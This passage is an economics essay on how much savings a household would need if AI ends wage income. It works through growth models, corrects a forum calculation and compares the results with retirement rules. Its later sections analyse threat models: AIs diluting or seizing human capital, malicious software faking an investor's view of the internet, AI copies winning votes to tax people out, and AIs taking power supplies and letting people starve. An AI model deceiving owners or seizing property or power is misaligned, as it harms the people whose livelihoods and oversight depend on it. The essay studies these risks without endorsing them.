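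Explosive growth would also require people to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. Moll and Imas doubt that they would, because some jobs are too messy to automate, some services are valuable because a person provides them, and some physical inputs are scarce. Suppose that half of all spending goes to things that machines make alone, whose output grows by 30 percent a year, and half goes to things that need people, whose output grows by 2 percent. Total output grows by 16 percent at first. But the machine-made goods soon become so cheap that, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they take only 8 percent of spending after ten years. Total growth is then about 4 percent, even though the output of machine-made goods is still growing by 30 percent a year.

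Explosive growth would require people to buy the extra output and firms to invest enough to produce it. Neither is certain when many customers have just lost their wages.

The fourth assumption is that AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. Weak links make such damage much worse. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two results from Jones and Tonetti about tasks worth 1 percent of output. If these tasks become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 percent. If they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent. The second result follows from the formula above with an elasticity of 0.2, a lower value than in the March version of the paper. *m* is then 4, so a tenfold fall makes the broken task's term 10⁴ times as large, and output falls to

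(0.99 + 0.01 × 10,000)^(−1/4) ≈ 0.32

of what it was. The loss would shrink as people and machines moved over to help with the broken task. Neely's example from ordinary life is a new router at one radio facility in Arkansas, which flooded the American aviation network with data and stopped flights across the country.

Finally, AI would have to automate research and make technology itself grow explosively. But research has weak links too. Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may well learn to make those decisions, though many experiments would still take time.

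Each of the five assumptions can hold partly, so requiring all of them is less demanding than it may sound. A few expensive cyberattacks would not keep growth in single digits if everything else went well, and spending on human services matters less if machines can soon provide those too. Moll and Imas also limit their claim to 10 or 15 years, and a household in its forties may need its savings for much longer.

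### Would the weak links last?

Most critics accept the arithmetic of weak links but dispute how long people will remain the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that a growth economist from ten years earlier would have recognised all the parts of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, each new idea improves machines in general. Coey expects companies to aim their research instead at whatever is limiting production. The incentive to do so could become strong. In the spending example, 92 percent of spending after ten years goes to things that still need people, so a company that automates them has nearly the whole economy as its market.

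Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number can grow with investment, and allowing AI to improve itself faster than it improves other technology. Digital workers alone would make little difference, because the model already counts an AI that can do a task as a machine, and an AI that can't do the task doesn't help with a weak link. A stronger point is that the model's numbers come from decades in which machines learned one task at a time, and AI may have changed those numbers. It might, for instance, make it easier for scientists to build on earlier work.

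Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

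McCluskey thinks that Jones and Tonetti's model would give explosive growth with these assumptions, and that is probably right. They disagree much more about robots than about economics. Even if capable robots existed in 2030, factories would still have to build hundreds of millions of them, and customers and regulators would have to accept them in hospitals and schools. A few years' delay at each stage would matter a great deal to a household with ten years' savings, even if it mattered little to economic history.

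Potlogea and Ho doubt that automation needs to be nearly complete before growth takes off. In their simulations, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of useful tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires AI to do closer to 50 to 70 percent of them. How soon growth accelerates depends on how easily tasks can replace one another.

Slow automation doesn't rule out an explosion either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn tasks from the data that production generates. When the model leads to full automation in the long run, the share of tasks left to people shrinks very slowly, following a power law. It might be, for example, 10 percent after 10 years, 5 percent after 20 and 2.5 percent after 40. Growth still explodes once the economy can keep accumulating capital, while wages stagnate in the long run.

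The economist Pascual Restrepo questions whether all the remaining human work would hold growth back. *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Generating electricity is plausibly bottleneck work, and live theatre supplementary. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any economically valuable work with enough computing power. As computing power expands, it becomes worth using for all bottleneck work, however much that work requires. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but output then grows with computing power whether they do it or not. Their wages can't rise above the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

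Jones and Tonetti's model has no supplementary work, because every task in it is necessary. If parents insist on human kindergarten teachers, kindergartens can eventually hold back the whole economy in their model, while in Restrepo's the economy can keep growing as the teachers work as before. Restrepo has the better argument about the distant future, at least if AI really can do all the work that growth requires. But Jones and Tonetti's main claim is about how long it takes to get there, which an argument about the eventual outcome doesn't settle.

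### What the household would have to plan for

If weak links do last for decades, many workers have less to fear than the household in our example. Jones's slides cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of the job. The remaining tasks can become more valuable when machines take over most of a job, but wages fall when machines take over all of it, as self-driving cars might do to Uber drivers. A household could therefore lose its income even if the economy is growing at 2 or 3 percent and most other people still have work. Retraining for one of the remaining human jobs might then help it more than any investment.

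If it can't find such a job, it faces the same problem as anyone who retires early. With $120,000 and spending of $12,000 a year, the sums at ordinary real returns are:

| Real return | $120,000 lasts | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 years | $600,000 |
| 4% | 13 years | $300,000 |
| 6.5% | 17 years | $185,000 |

The last row uses Korinek and colleagues' average return on all American capital, which is optimistic for a small saver. At a 4 percent return, a household that needs its money to last 45 years rather than forever could manage with about $249,000, which is still twice what it has.

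Growth at Moll and Imas's baseline would help only a little. If the economy always reinvests the same share of output and the capital share stays at 40 percent, faster growth gradually makes capital scarcer relative to output and raises its return. Suppose total growth jumps from 2 to 4.5 percent a year on the day the wages stop, and the household earns the average return on all capital. Its return starts at 6.5 percent, passes 9 percent after 12 years and would eventually approach 10.6 percent. But after 12 years the household has spent nearly half of its savings, and the higher return on the rest does not cover its bills. The savings run out after about 20 years instead of 17.

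## The view that modest savings are enough

Explosive growth could let this household live on its capital, perhaps with money to spare. In *niplav's shortform*, a page of brief notes on an online forum, niplav calculated that someone who spends $1,000 a month and loses all wages at the start of the acceleration needs about $71,000 to live on indefinitely. That is less than six years' spending. Our household has the same budget and $120,000, so by this estimate it would be safe.

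The model starts from the pace of recent decades, in which the world economy has doubled about every 20 years. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last, until the economy doubles every year. The person's savings grow at the same rate as the economy. Spending stays at $1,000 a month, prices don't change, nobody takes the savings away, and neither governments nor AI companies give any help. A computer program tries every starting sum from $1 to $250,000, multiplying the savings by the economy's growth each month and subtracting $1,000, to find the smallest sum that lasts 60 years. By then growth is so fast that any remaining savings would last forever.

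Losing all wages is a less extreme assumption than it may sound. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers AI that can replace people in every kind of work, and guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. But Barnett also thinks that wages may hold up or even rise for many years after such AI spreads, as long as technology improves quickly, and that they will fall when land and energy become the limit. A household that lost its wages that late would already have had years of high returns. By contrast, niplav's person loses all wages while the economy is still growing by 3.5 percent a year.

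### What a future year of spending costs today

Required capital is the present value of all future spending, and it is easy to work out when savings grow in step with the economy. A dollar saved today becomes two dollars when the economy has doubled and eight when it has doubled three times. So a year's spending of $12,000 costs the full $12,000 if it comes right away, $6,000 if it comes when the economy is twice as large, and $1,500 if it comes when the economy is eight times as large. Adding up these costs over all future years gives

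required capital = *c* × ∫ *Y*(0)/*Y*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 onwards

where *c* is annual spending and *Y*(*t*) is the economy's output after *t* years. The integral comes out as a number of years. If it is 15, the household needs 15 years' spending, whatever its budget.

While the economy doubles every *T* years, *Y*(0)/*Y*(*t*) equals 2^(−*t*/*T*). Over the first doubling, the integral is *T*/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 × *T*. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the household therefore needs savings worth 14.4 years' spending to cover it, compared with 20 years' spending if the savings earned nothing. Later doublings require much less, because they are shorter and the savings set aside for them have had longer to grow.

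### From $71,000 to $231,000

niplav's figure follows if the growth rate starts rising at once and climbs in a straight line, reaching one doubling a year after 20 years. On that path the economy is 1.8 times its original size after five years, 7.5 times after ten and about 1,500 times after 20. The monthly costs add up to $70,800. The first five years account for $48,400 of this, the next five for $18,800, and all the years after that for only $3,600.

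In words, niplav describes the economy as "first doubling in 20, then in 10, then in 5" years and so on, but on the straight-line path the first doubling takes only five and a half years, and growth passes 30 percent a year in under seven. The mistake seems to come from leaving out the first doubling. The code for a second version of the calculation does this when it sets the length of the climb by adding 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 1 years and rounding up to 20.

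With the missing 20 years put back, the climb takes 40 years, but the need rises only to about $95,000. The shape of the path matters more than its length. On a straight line, growth begins to pick up in the first month. On the path that niplav describes, it doesn't pick up at all for 20 years. The costs for that path are:

| Length of doubling | Size of economy when it begins | Years of spending to set aside now | Cost at $12,000 a year |
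|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 | 14.43 | $173,100 |
| 10 years | 2 | 3.61 | $43,300 |
| 5 years | 4 | 0.90 | $10,800 |
| 2.5 years | 8 | 0.23 | $2,700 |
| 1.25 years | 16 | 0.06 | $700 |
| 1 year each, for ever | 32 | 0.05 | $500 |
| **Total** | | **about 19.3** | **about $231,000** |

The household would need more than three times niplav's figure, and nearly twice what it has.

It is a little artificial for growth to jump from 3.5 to 7 percent on a particular day. On the smooth hyperbola described earlier, which has the same doublings, output is

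*Y*(*t*) = *Y*(0) / (1 − *t*/40)

so *Y*(0)/*Y*(*t*) is now simply 1 − *t*/40. On a graph it is a straight line that falls from 1 to 0 over 40 years, and the area under it is a triangle:

½ × 40 × 1 = 20 years' spending

The household would need $240,000, slightly more than before, because smooth growth starts at 2.5 percent a year instead of 3.5. Capping growth at one doubling a year at the end, as niplav does, would add only about $300.

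The triangle also implies that, on a smooth hyperbolic path, a household without wages needs savings equal to as many years' spending as the economy's next doubling will take. If infinite output is 30 years away, for example, the next doubling takes 15 years, so the household needs 15 years' spending. Ours starts with ten years' spending, half of what it needs, but its savings grow with the economy as long as its wages cover its spending. If the wages last nearly 12 more years, the savings will reach about $170,000, or 14 years' spending, and the next doubling will also take about 14 years. From then on, the household could live on its savings alone.

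niplav thought that losing the job somewhat later would make little difference, and tested this by starting the program with a doubling time of 15 years instead of 20. The need falls only from about $71,000 to about $68,000, but that is because the climb to yearly doubling still takes 20 years. On the smooth hyperbola, the same change lowers the need from $240,000 to $180,000.

If growth never speeds up, so that the economy and the savings keep doubling every 20 years, the integral is 20/ln 2, or about 28.9 years' spending. The table gives all these results, along with those for a household that spends $40,000 a year:

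| How the economy grows | Years of spending | At $12,000 a year | At $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth climbs in a straight line to yearly doubling after 20 years | 5.9 | $71,000 | $236,000 |
| The same climb over 40 years | 7.9 | $95,000 | $315,000 |
| Doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, then one a year | 19.3 | $231,000 | $770,000 |
| Smooth hyperbola, first doubling in 20 years | 20 | $240,000 | $800,000 |
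| One doubling every 20 years for ever | 28.9 | $346,000 | $1,154,000 |

Few people would call $770,000 modest savings. The hopeful view therefore depends heavily on growth picking up soon after the wages stop.

### The slow years set the price

In the stepped example, $173,000 of the $231,000 pays for the first 20 years, before growth speeds up. The next ten years take another $43,000. Everything from year 35 onwards, when growth is above 30 percent a year, costs less than $4,000.

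The peak growth rate therefore has little effect on how much the household needs. It would need $238,000 instead of $231,000 if growth rose to 15 percent a year and stayed there, and $260,000 if growth never exceeded 7 percent. Whether growth can reach 30 percent, which economists dispute, matters much less to the household than whether growth over the next ten years will be 3 percent or 7.

Small differences in initial savings do have enormous effects later. With $10,000 less than it needs, the household runs out of money after nearly 32 years, about three years before growth passes 30 percent. If it starts with $10,000 more than it needs, it has a surplus of $320,000 after 39 years, which then doubles every year and exceeds $300 million ten years later. Our household's $120,000 is far below the amount it needs and lasts only about twelve and a half years.

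All these calculations use a return of at least 2.5 percent after inflation during the slow years, which money in a bank may not earn. If its savings only kept pace with inflation, the household would need its annual spending times the number of years it waits, or $240,000 for 20 years. It would also need something left at the end, though not much if growth is very fast by then. A fall in the market during the wait could raise the amount needed further.

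For the same reason, a little income in the slow years helps a great deal. niplav's model assumes no outside income, but part-time work or a benefit worth $7,700 a year for the first 20 years would close the whole gap between $120,000 and $231,000. After that, the household could live on its capital alone.

### Compared with an ordinary retirement

People who stop work today face a similar problem without expecting a boom. A common rule is to save 25 times annual spending. It is based on William Bengen's 1994 finding that a retiree could have taken out 4 percent of the starting sum each year, adjusted for inflation, without running out of money. The investment research firm Morningstar uses estimates of future returns instead of historical returns. Its latest figure is 3.9 percent (*The State of Retirement Income*, 2025), which is meant to give a 90 percent chance of having money left after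 30 years. At that rate, a household needs 25.6 times its annual spending, or about $308,000 for our household and $1,026,000 for one that spends $40,000 a year.

Even if growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year, the household needs about three quarters as much savings as a cautious retiree who expects nothing unusual. That comparison overstates how much the boom helps, because the retiree's savings have to last only 30 years. Over 30 years, the household would need $216,000 if growth sped up in steps and $224,000 if it never sped up. A 65-year-old who loses a job at the start of the acceleration can therefore almost ignore it, but a 30-year-old can't, because most of the boom's benefit comes after the first 30 years.

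Both of these 30-year figures are well below the retiree's $308,000, partly because they are based on a steady return. Real investments have bad years, and a retiree who sells shares after a crash to pay for groceries has fewer left when prices recover. niplav's model has no bad years, so even $231,000 includes no safety margin.

Morningstar also finds that retirees can start by taking out as much as 5.7 percent if they are willing to adjust their spending. That lowers the starting sum to 17.5 times spending, or $211,000 for our household, which is less than it would need on the stepped path to explosive growth. But cutting back is much easier on $40,000 a year than on $12,000, where most of the money goes on food and rent.

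### A small share of a much larger economy

Many people who expect modest savings to be enough argue, without doing sums like these, that an explosive economy would be so rich that even a tiny share of it would buy a comfortable life. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He expected machines with human-level minds, most likely computer copies of human brains, to take over most work. The wealth of people who owned real estate, or businesses that build and maintain the machines, would then grow about as fast as the economy, and "any small part of this wealth should allow humans to live comfortably somewhere".

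Hanson later wrote a book about such a world, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for an emulated brain). In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), humans live far from the ems' cities, "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". Hanson compares them to foragers and subsistence farmers, whom our industrial world has marginalized. Caplan, also an economist, calls this a bizarre use of "marginalized". But the retired humans could be both comfortable and marginalized, because they may own a negligible share of the economy and still be able to buy everything they want.

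The arithmetic supports Hanson's view once growth is fast. When the economy doubles every year, a household whose savings grow at the same rate can spend $12,000 a year forever if it starts with about $17,000, or $40,000 a year if it starts with about $58,000. Many ordinary families in rich countries have that much. But a household that owns nothing when the boom arrives, perhaps because it has spent its savings on groceries, gains nothing from even a thousandfold rise in the value of capital.

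The wait could be very short in Hanson's version. He notes that farming populations doubled about 250 times as fast as hunter-gatherers had, and that the industrial economy has doubled about 60 times as fast as the farming one. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change.

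Suppose growth rises steadily over those three years and then stays at one doubling a year. A household that loses its wages at the first noticeable change needs about 2.6 years' spending, or $31,000, which is less than half of niplav's figure. If it loses its wages ten years earlier, while the economy is still doubling every 15 years, it needs $116,000, because it also has to live through the ten years before the boom. Our household could just about cover the $116,000 if nothing went wrong.

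There is some reason to expect the wait to be short. In Hanson's account, machines speed up growth by taking over many human jobs at once, so wages would collapse at about the time the boom began. Barnett describes how low wages and high returns could also arrive together if AI workers multiplied much faster than factories, roads and railways. In the standard formula, with a capital share of 40 percent, multiplying the number of workers by ten without adding capital would cut wages by about 60 percent and make each unit of capital earn about four times as much. A household that owned part of a railway would then earn more from it as its wages fell.

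These arguments are about average wages, but a household depends on the wages from particular jobs. A translator or driver could lose their job ten years before most other people do. Hanson's timetable is also based on only two earlier jumps in growth (or four, counting the speculative ones before humans existed), which is weak evidence for a schedule measured in years.

### Living on other people's shares

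Some versions of the argument rely on gifts instead of savings. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* uses the example of American billionaires giving 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners. Their fortunes would have to double 16 times before that gift could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. At one doubling a month, this would take 16 months. If the fortunes grew with the economy on niplav's stepped path, the doublings would take nearly 50 years, and by then our household would have been destitute for more than 37 years.

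Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical boom that is even faster, in which money grows about a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invested half of one year's payment would have $25 million at the start of the next. At that rate of return, less than $2,000 would support our household forever, so almost any savings would be enough. But in this example the basic income covers living costs, and investments only affect who becomes rich.

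Astral Codex Ten's later post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* tells readers they will be fine even if a few oligarchs end up owning nearly everything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, and the post jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of his galaxies. If a donor were that rich, a tiny fraction of the fortune would be enough for everyone. But the household would then be living on the donor's capital rather than its own savings.

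Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagree about how far to trust such generosity. Some point out that over 200 billionaires have promised to give away at least half their wealth, and that one of them might be enough to provide for everybody. Another, who has spent most of a career working with charities, answers that even sincere donors pay for narrow projects, and that only governments can raise living standards across a whole population. That seems right while growth is still slow. Paying $12,000 a year to a hundred million people would cost $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any private fortune today. A few rich people could afford it only after several more doublings.

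Another commenter thinks that savings would matter in only a narrow range of futures, because voters can give themselves an income if today's political order survives, and nobody should expect their property rights to survive if it doesn't. But a government could protect property for 20 years and still pay the unemployed less than they need, and savings would then matter a great deal. The claim about property rights is harder to answer. *On owning galaxies* ridicules the idea that shares in an AI company will one day be exchangeable for moons, and attributes the belief that property will survive such an upheaval to "a huge lack of imagination".

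## The view that human owners will not keep their capital

The calculations above assume that the household's savings grow as fast as the economy and that nobody takes them. Sceptics doubt that either assumption will hold once people own capital but no longer do any of the work. They describe four ways such owners could lose out, most of which would not require misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend).

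| How owners lose | What has to be true | Does it need misaligned AI? | What the household risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | New capital outgrows old capital, and others own the new | No | Mainly its share |
| Poor oversight | Owners cannot check what managers and brokers do | No, dishonest people with obedient AI are enough | Its consumption |
| Lost leverage | The state no longer needs its citizens' work, taxes or military service | No | Its consumption |
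| AIs in power | AIs can vote, tax or seize property | Yes, or at least AI that is indifferent to people | Its consumption |

### Landowners and industrialists

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in nearly every society and usually controlled the government. They had the money to build the mills and railways, but within a century or two they had been overtaken by industrialists, many of whom had started with a small loan and a single workshop. Sceptics think that AI systems will overtake human owners in the same way.

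Landowners had done well because farming was predictable. A landlord knew what a field would yield, and a tenant with nowhere else to go had to hand over nearly everything beyond the family's bare needs. A factory earned far more than a field of the same size, but only its builder knew how much more, so the landlord could not raise the rent to match. Successful industrialists paid for their next factories out of profits, without selling landowners shares in the business.

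AIs that worked for themselves and kept some of their earnings could outgrow today's owners in the same way. Even a small gap between the growth of owners' wealth and the growth of the economy adds up over many doublings. In the table below, human owners start with all the wealth, which then grows at a fraction of the economy's growth rate because newcomers capture the rest. The two middle columns ignore spending. The last column shows the capital our household needs on the smooth hyperbolic path described earlier, with growth capped at one doubling a year.

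| Owners' growth rate compared with the economy's | Owners' wealth after the economy has doubled ten times | Their share of all wealth by then | Household's required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,024 times | 100% | $240,000 |
| 90% | 512 times | 50% | $253,000 |
| 50% | 32 times | 3% | $324,000 |
| 25% | 5.7 times | 0.6% | $408,000 |

If owners' wealth grows half as fast as the economy, they end up with 3 percent of it but are 32 times as rich as before. The household's required capital rises by about a third. Dilution could therefore make humanity lose control of the economy long before a careful household could no longer afford groceries. The main exception is anything in fixed supply, such as land.

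Humanity's total share of wealth falls only if AIs keep some wealth for themselves. If every AI worked faithfully for its owner, all the gains would go to people, though perhaps not to this household.

Defenders of ownership point out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. That fits the table, since a family can live comfortably after losing its dominance. But the people we still think of as nobles are not representative. Europe had three or four million nobles in the 18th century, and probably few of their descendants could live on rents today. Some families lost their land to revolutions and reforms, and no rate of return could have made up for that.

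### Owners who cannot check

Shareholders rarely know much about how their companies are run, and managers can take advantage of this. A person with shares in 500 companies has little reason to study any of them closely. If AIs ran the companies, they would make decisions faster than people could follow, often in lines of business that few people understood. People might then legally own the economy but have very little control over it.

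Small investors also have to trust other people's records of what they own. If malicious software showed an investor a false version of the internet, the trading app could show their shares in a chip company as worthless. News sites and the investor's favourite video channels, all generated on the spot, would carry explanations for the loss, and a machine would answer any call to the police. The investor might well sell for almost nothing.

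More ordinary methods could also work. The majority owners of an AI company could sell it at a low price to another company they own, or pay themselves large salaries out of money that should have gone to all shareholders as dividends. The law protects small shareholders against much of this, but someone has to notice it and prove it in court.

Even modest skimming would hurt the household during the slow years. If managers and brokers quietly took 2 percent of its assets every year, the capital it needs on the smooth hyperbola would rise from $240,000 to about $320,000, because the return is only about 2.5 percent at the start and the skimming would take most of it. Once the economy is doubling every year, the household would hardly notice the same 2 percent.

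AI could also make owners safer. A household that could never read 500 annual reports could have an AI read them all, check its holdings every day and join lawsuits on its behalf. The household would need to be sure that the AI was loyal and that nobody had tampered with it. People also owned property before photographs and recordings existed, by relying on institutions with reputations to protect. So it seems more likely that many small investors would lose a little and a minority would lose everything than that all of them would lose everything.

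### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Lawsuits help only if courts enforce the claims of people who contribute nothing to the economy. Since the Industrial Revolution, governments have had practical reasons to look after ordinary citizens. They needed educated workers, soldiers and taxpayers, who could strike or refuse to fight. If AI did the work and the fighting, and AI companies paid most of the taxes, those reasons would largely disappear.

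In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the researcher Jan Kulveit's warning that people will lose control of the state as their share of capital and their capacity for violence both fall towards zero. Mowshowitz argues that any support for people without capital would then be charity, although a very small tax could pay for it. Giving $12,000 a year to all eight billion people would cost $96 trillion, which is most of what the world produces today but would be between 1 and 2 percent of output after six doublings of the economy.

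Capital gives small investors very little bargaining power to replace what their work used to give them. A government can tax a data centre or direct its use regardless of who holds the shares. A household with $120,000 in an index fund can't threaten to build the next one elsewhere, as a billionaire can.

Perfectly obedient AI would make this problem worse, because a ruler who had it would need few human allies. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* argues that a group seizing power with AI might have to buy off some people, but far fewer than all property owners. Rich and well-connected owners might therefore keep their property while ordinary savers lost theirs.

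Retired people are an obvious counterexample to this view. They do no paid work, yet younger people pay for their pensions and don't take their houses. Younger people expect to grow old, they care about their parents, and they would find it hard to organise against such a large group of voters. AIs might not share the first two motives, and they might be much better at organising.

As long as only people vote, though, those without work would be most of the electorate in a fully automated democracy. Sceptics argue that such a democracy would not last, because only habit and goodwill would support it. They may be right over a century. But habit could do much to preserve it over the 10 or 20 years that matter most to our household, since courts, constitutions and land registries don't vanish when their economic basis does. This is less comforting in a dictatorship, where citizens have no votes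 to begin with.

### When AIs vote, tax and seize

Things would be different if AIs became citizens or took control of the state. Mowshowitz thinks human owners will lose their capital whether or not the law lets AIs own property. If AIs can't own property, they will struggle to do business, and the property system will work badly. If they can, they will be the best investors and end up with practically all the capital, even if nobody takes people's property. And if people lost their wealth too slowly, Mowshowitz would expect AIs to take it while respecting one another's property, as has often happened to rich groups without power.

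AIs could also take human owners' capital legally. They can copy themselves, so a country that gave each copy a vote would soon have an AI majority. Suppose this majority taxed all land at its full rental value, and the site of the household's flat could earn $200,000 a year as part of a data centre. The household would owe nearly 17 times its annual budget each year, and it couldn't escape by selling, because no one would pay for land if the tax took everything it could earn. The law would not single out human beings, because AI landowners would pay the same tax.

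Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, take no firm view on whether AIs should vote, but they oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely. They note that foreign companies and resident non-citizens own property in many countries without full political rights, and that few governments tax these owners into ruin, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them.

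### Peace through trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, because this would make people safer. They describe a game between humanity and AIs. If one side attacks and the other does not, the attacker gets a payoff of 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had left each other alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

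Contracts also let the two sides trade. Suppose each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than 5,000, so peaceful trade leaves each side better off than even a successful surprise attack would. The two sides could still attack each other if each expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help both sides expect peace instead.

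They leave out discounting, and write that including it would in general just require more exchanges. That is true only at low discount rates, because even endless trade has a limited present value, and at high rates it is worth less than an attack. If the two sides trade once a day and discount the future at 10 percent a year, trading forever is worth about 11,500 today, more than twice as much as an attack. At 30 percent, it is worth about 4,200, which is less than an attack. The break-even rate is just under 25 percent.

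These numbers are illustrative, but the problem is real. In an explosive economy, an attacker could invest what it seized and earn 30 percent or more a year. Peace would still be more profitable than attacking if the gains from trading with people grew nearly as fast as the economy, but that is hard to believe once people are no longer needed for production.

For trade to continue, people must have something to sell. At first they would own the factories, power stations and chips that the first independent AIs would need. Renting these under human law would be much quicker for AIs than building a separate economy in the desert. Salib and Goldstein point out that this reason for peace lasts only until the AIs own these resources. After that, Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on people selling their labour.

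Labour can keep some value even if AIs do everything better. An AI that is short of computing power may prefer to pay people to look after its servers, because the computing needed to steer a repair robot could be used for more valuable work. But if the AI is short of energy, employing people is a poor choice, because they need energy to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

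Their argument therefore offers the least protection if human labour is worthless, which is when the household most needs it. Its members could go back to work if AIs still paid people well. Without that option they have to live on their capital, and the gains from trade that were supposed to protect that capital have gone. The household might still be safe if enough other people remained useful and the law protected everyone alike.

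### Peace through fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi also argues that AIs should own property, but for a reason that would hold even if nobody had done any useful work for a century. Everything in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all and share it out, and Alaska could not win a war against them. Every American outside Alaska would get about $3,000.

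Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because, if Alaskans could lose everything, so could Texans, and people who feared for their property would stop working and investing, which would make everyone poorer. Secure property is a focal point, a rule that people follow because each expects the others to follow it. It doesn't depend on the owner being liked, useful or able to fight back.

AIs with savings of their own would have the same reason to leave human savings alone. If other AIs confiscated people's shares, an AI could fear that its own shares would be next. Some who favour giving AIs a stake in the existing system compare this with taxes that support the elderly. Workers have no special affection for retired millionaires, but they pay these taxes because paying is easier than breaking the law or moving abroad. AIs might pay taxes to support people for the same reason, if the rates were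 reasonable.

If AIs kept their wages, shares in the companies that built them would earn less, though Assadi suggests that a company could own part of each AI it built. AIs would also build up capital faster, which would dilute households' share of it more quickly. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, whatever people do. The proposal could therefore make a household's consumption safer while its share of the economy shrinks.

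Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes able to do everything alone, because it would not need other owners or any rules shared with them. The argument also fails if AIs become so good at acting together that they no longer need property rights to avoid conflict. At the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of an explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone at 5 to 10 percent, far below Forethought's estimate of roughly 50 percent.

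On the hopeful view of modest savings, the household needs growth to speed up soon, but Assadi's protection works best when AIs join the economy gradually and come to depend on its rules. Both conditions can be met if growth reaches 30 percent a year over a decade or so, with many competing AIs, but this is much harder if the boom begins with one company's AI leaving all the others behind within a few months.

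### Where AIs would draw the line

AIs' fear of losing their own property protects people only if AIs think that a rule used against people could later be used against them. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan suggests that AIs could take the property of everyone who does nothing useful, which would not threaten AIs that still worked. Assadi answers that today's best AI will soon be obsolete. An AI that expects better models to replace it, and hopes to live on its savings afterwards, has the same interest as a human worker in protecting the retired.

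Filan then imagines top AIs that never become obsolete and do 60 percent of the work, while lesser AIs do the other 40 percent. Assadi replies that the lesser AIs might strike if they saw people lose their property, or demand higher wages for the risk. Filan says the top AIs could get rid of them and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi says the lesser AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first. The argument then depends on how hard it will be to destroy a data centre, which both treat as an open question.

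A distinction between humans and AIs would be a bigger problem for Assadi than one between useful and useless owners, because any AI may become obsolete but will never become human. If AIs took a seizure to apply only to humans, even the most outdated of them could expect their own property to be safe.

Past societies often respected the property of some groups but not others. In the 1830s, the American government drove the Cherokees off land it had recognised as theirs by treaty. Assadi calls this irrational even on selfish grounds, because other Native American nations stopped trusting American promises and the wars against them became more costly. But the fear of losing land spread among other Native Americans, while white farmers had little reason to think they would be next.

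Portugal's Inquisition offers Assadi more support. Inquisitors targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian who says that lenders could not recover their money from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became wary of doing business with any Portuguese merchant. Here the damage did spread beyond the targeted group, because credit tied the two groups together. But the Inquisition kept what it seized while others bore most of the losses, so it had little reason to stop.

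These cases suggest that people would be safer if AIs lent them money, owned companies jointly with them and depended on the same contracts. Shares in an index fund offer only part of this protection, because a computer could identify the human shareholders in a register and cancel their shares without interrupting production. The lasting damage would be a loss of confidence, which would depend on whether AIs thought the same could happen to them.

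Suppose that people own a share *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest, 1 − *h*. If the AIs seize people's share, they own everything, but there is a probability *p* that confidence in property fails, the property system collapses and they lose it all. Their expected wealth is then 1 − *p*, so seizure raises it only if *p* is smaller than *h*. When people own half of all wealth, the risk of collapse must be at least 50 percent to deter the AIs. When people own 3 percent, a 3 percent risk is enough. Dilution therefore gives people some protection against seizure, because it leaves less to take.

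The calculation treats AIs as a single group that shares the spoils and the risk. One AI, or one government, might keep most of the spoils and leave the risk to everyone else, as the Inquisition did. Filan raises a similar worry, that each AI might have a small chance, say 0.5 percent, of trying to seize people's capital, and that one seizure would make the next more likely. With 140 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 50 percent. Assadi hopes that the others would stop it to protect the system they all rely on.

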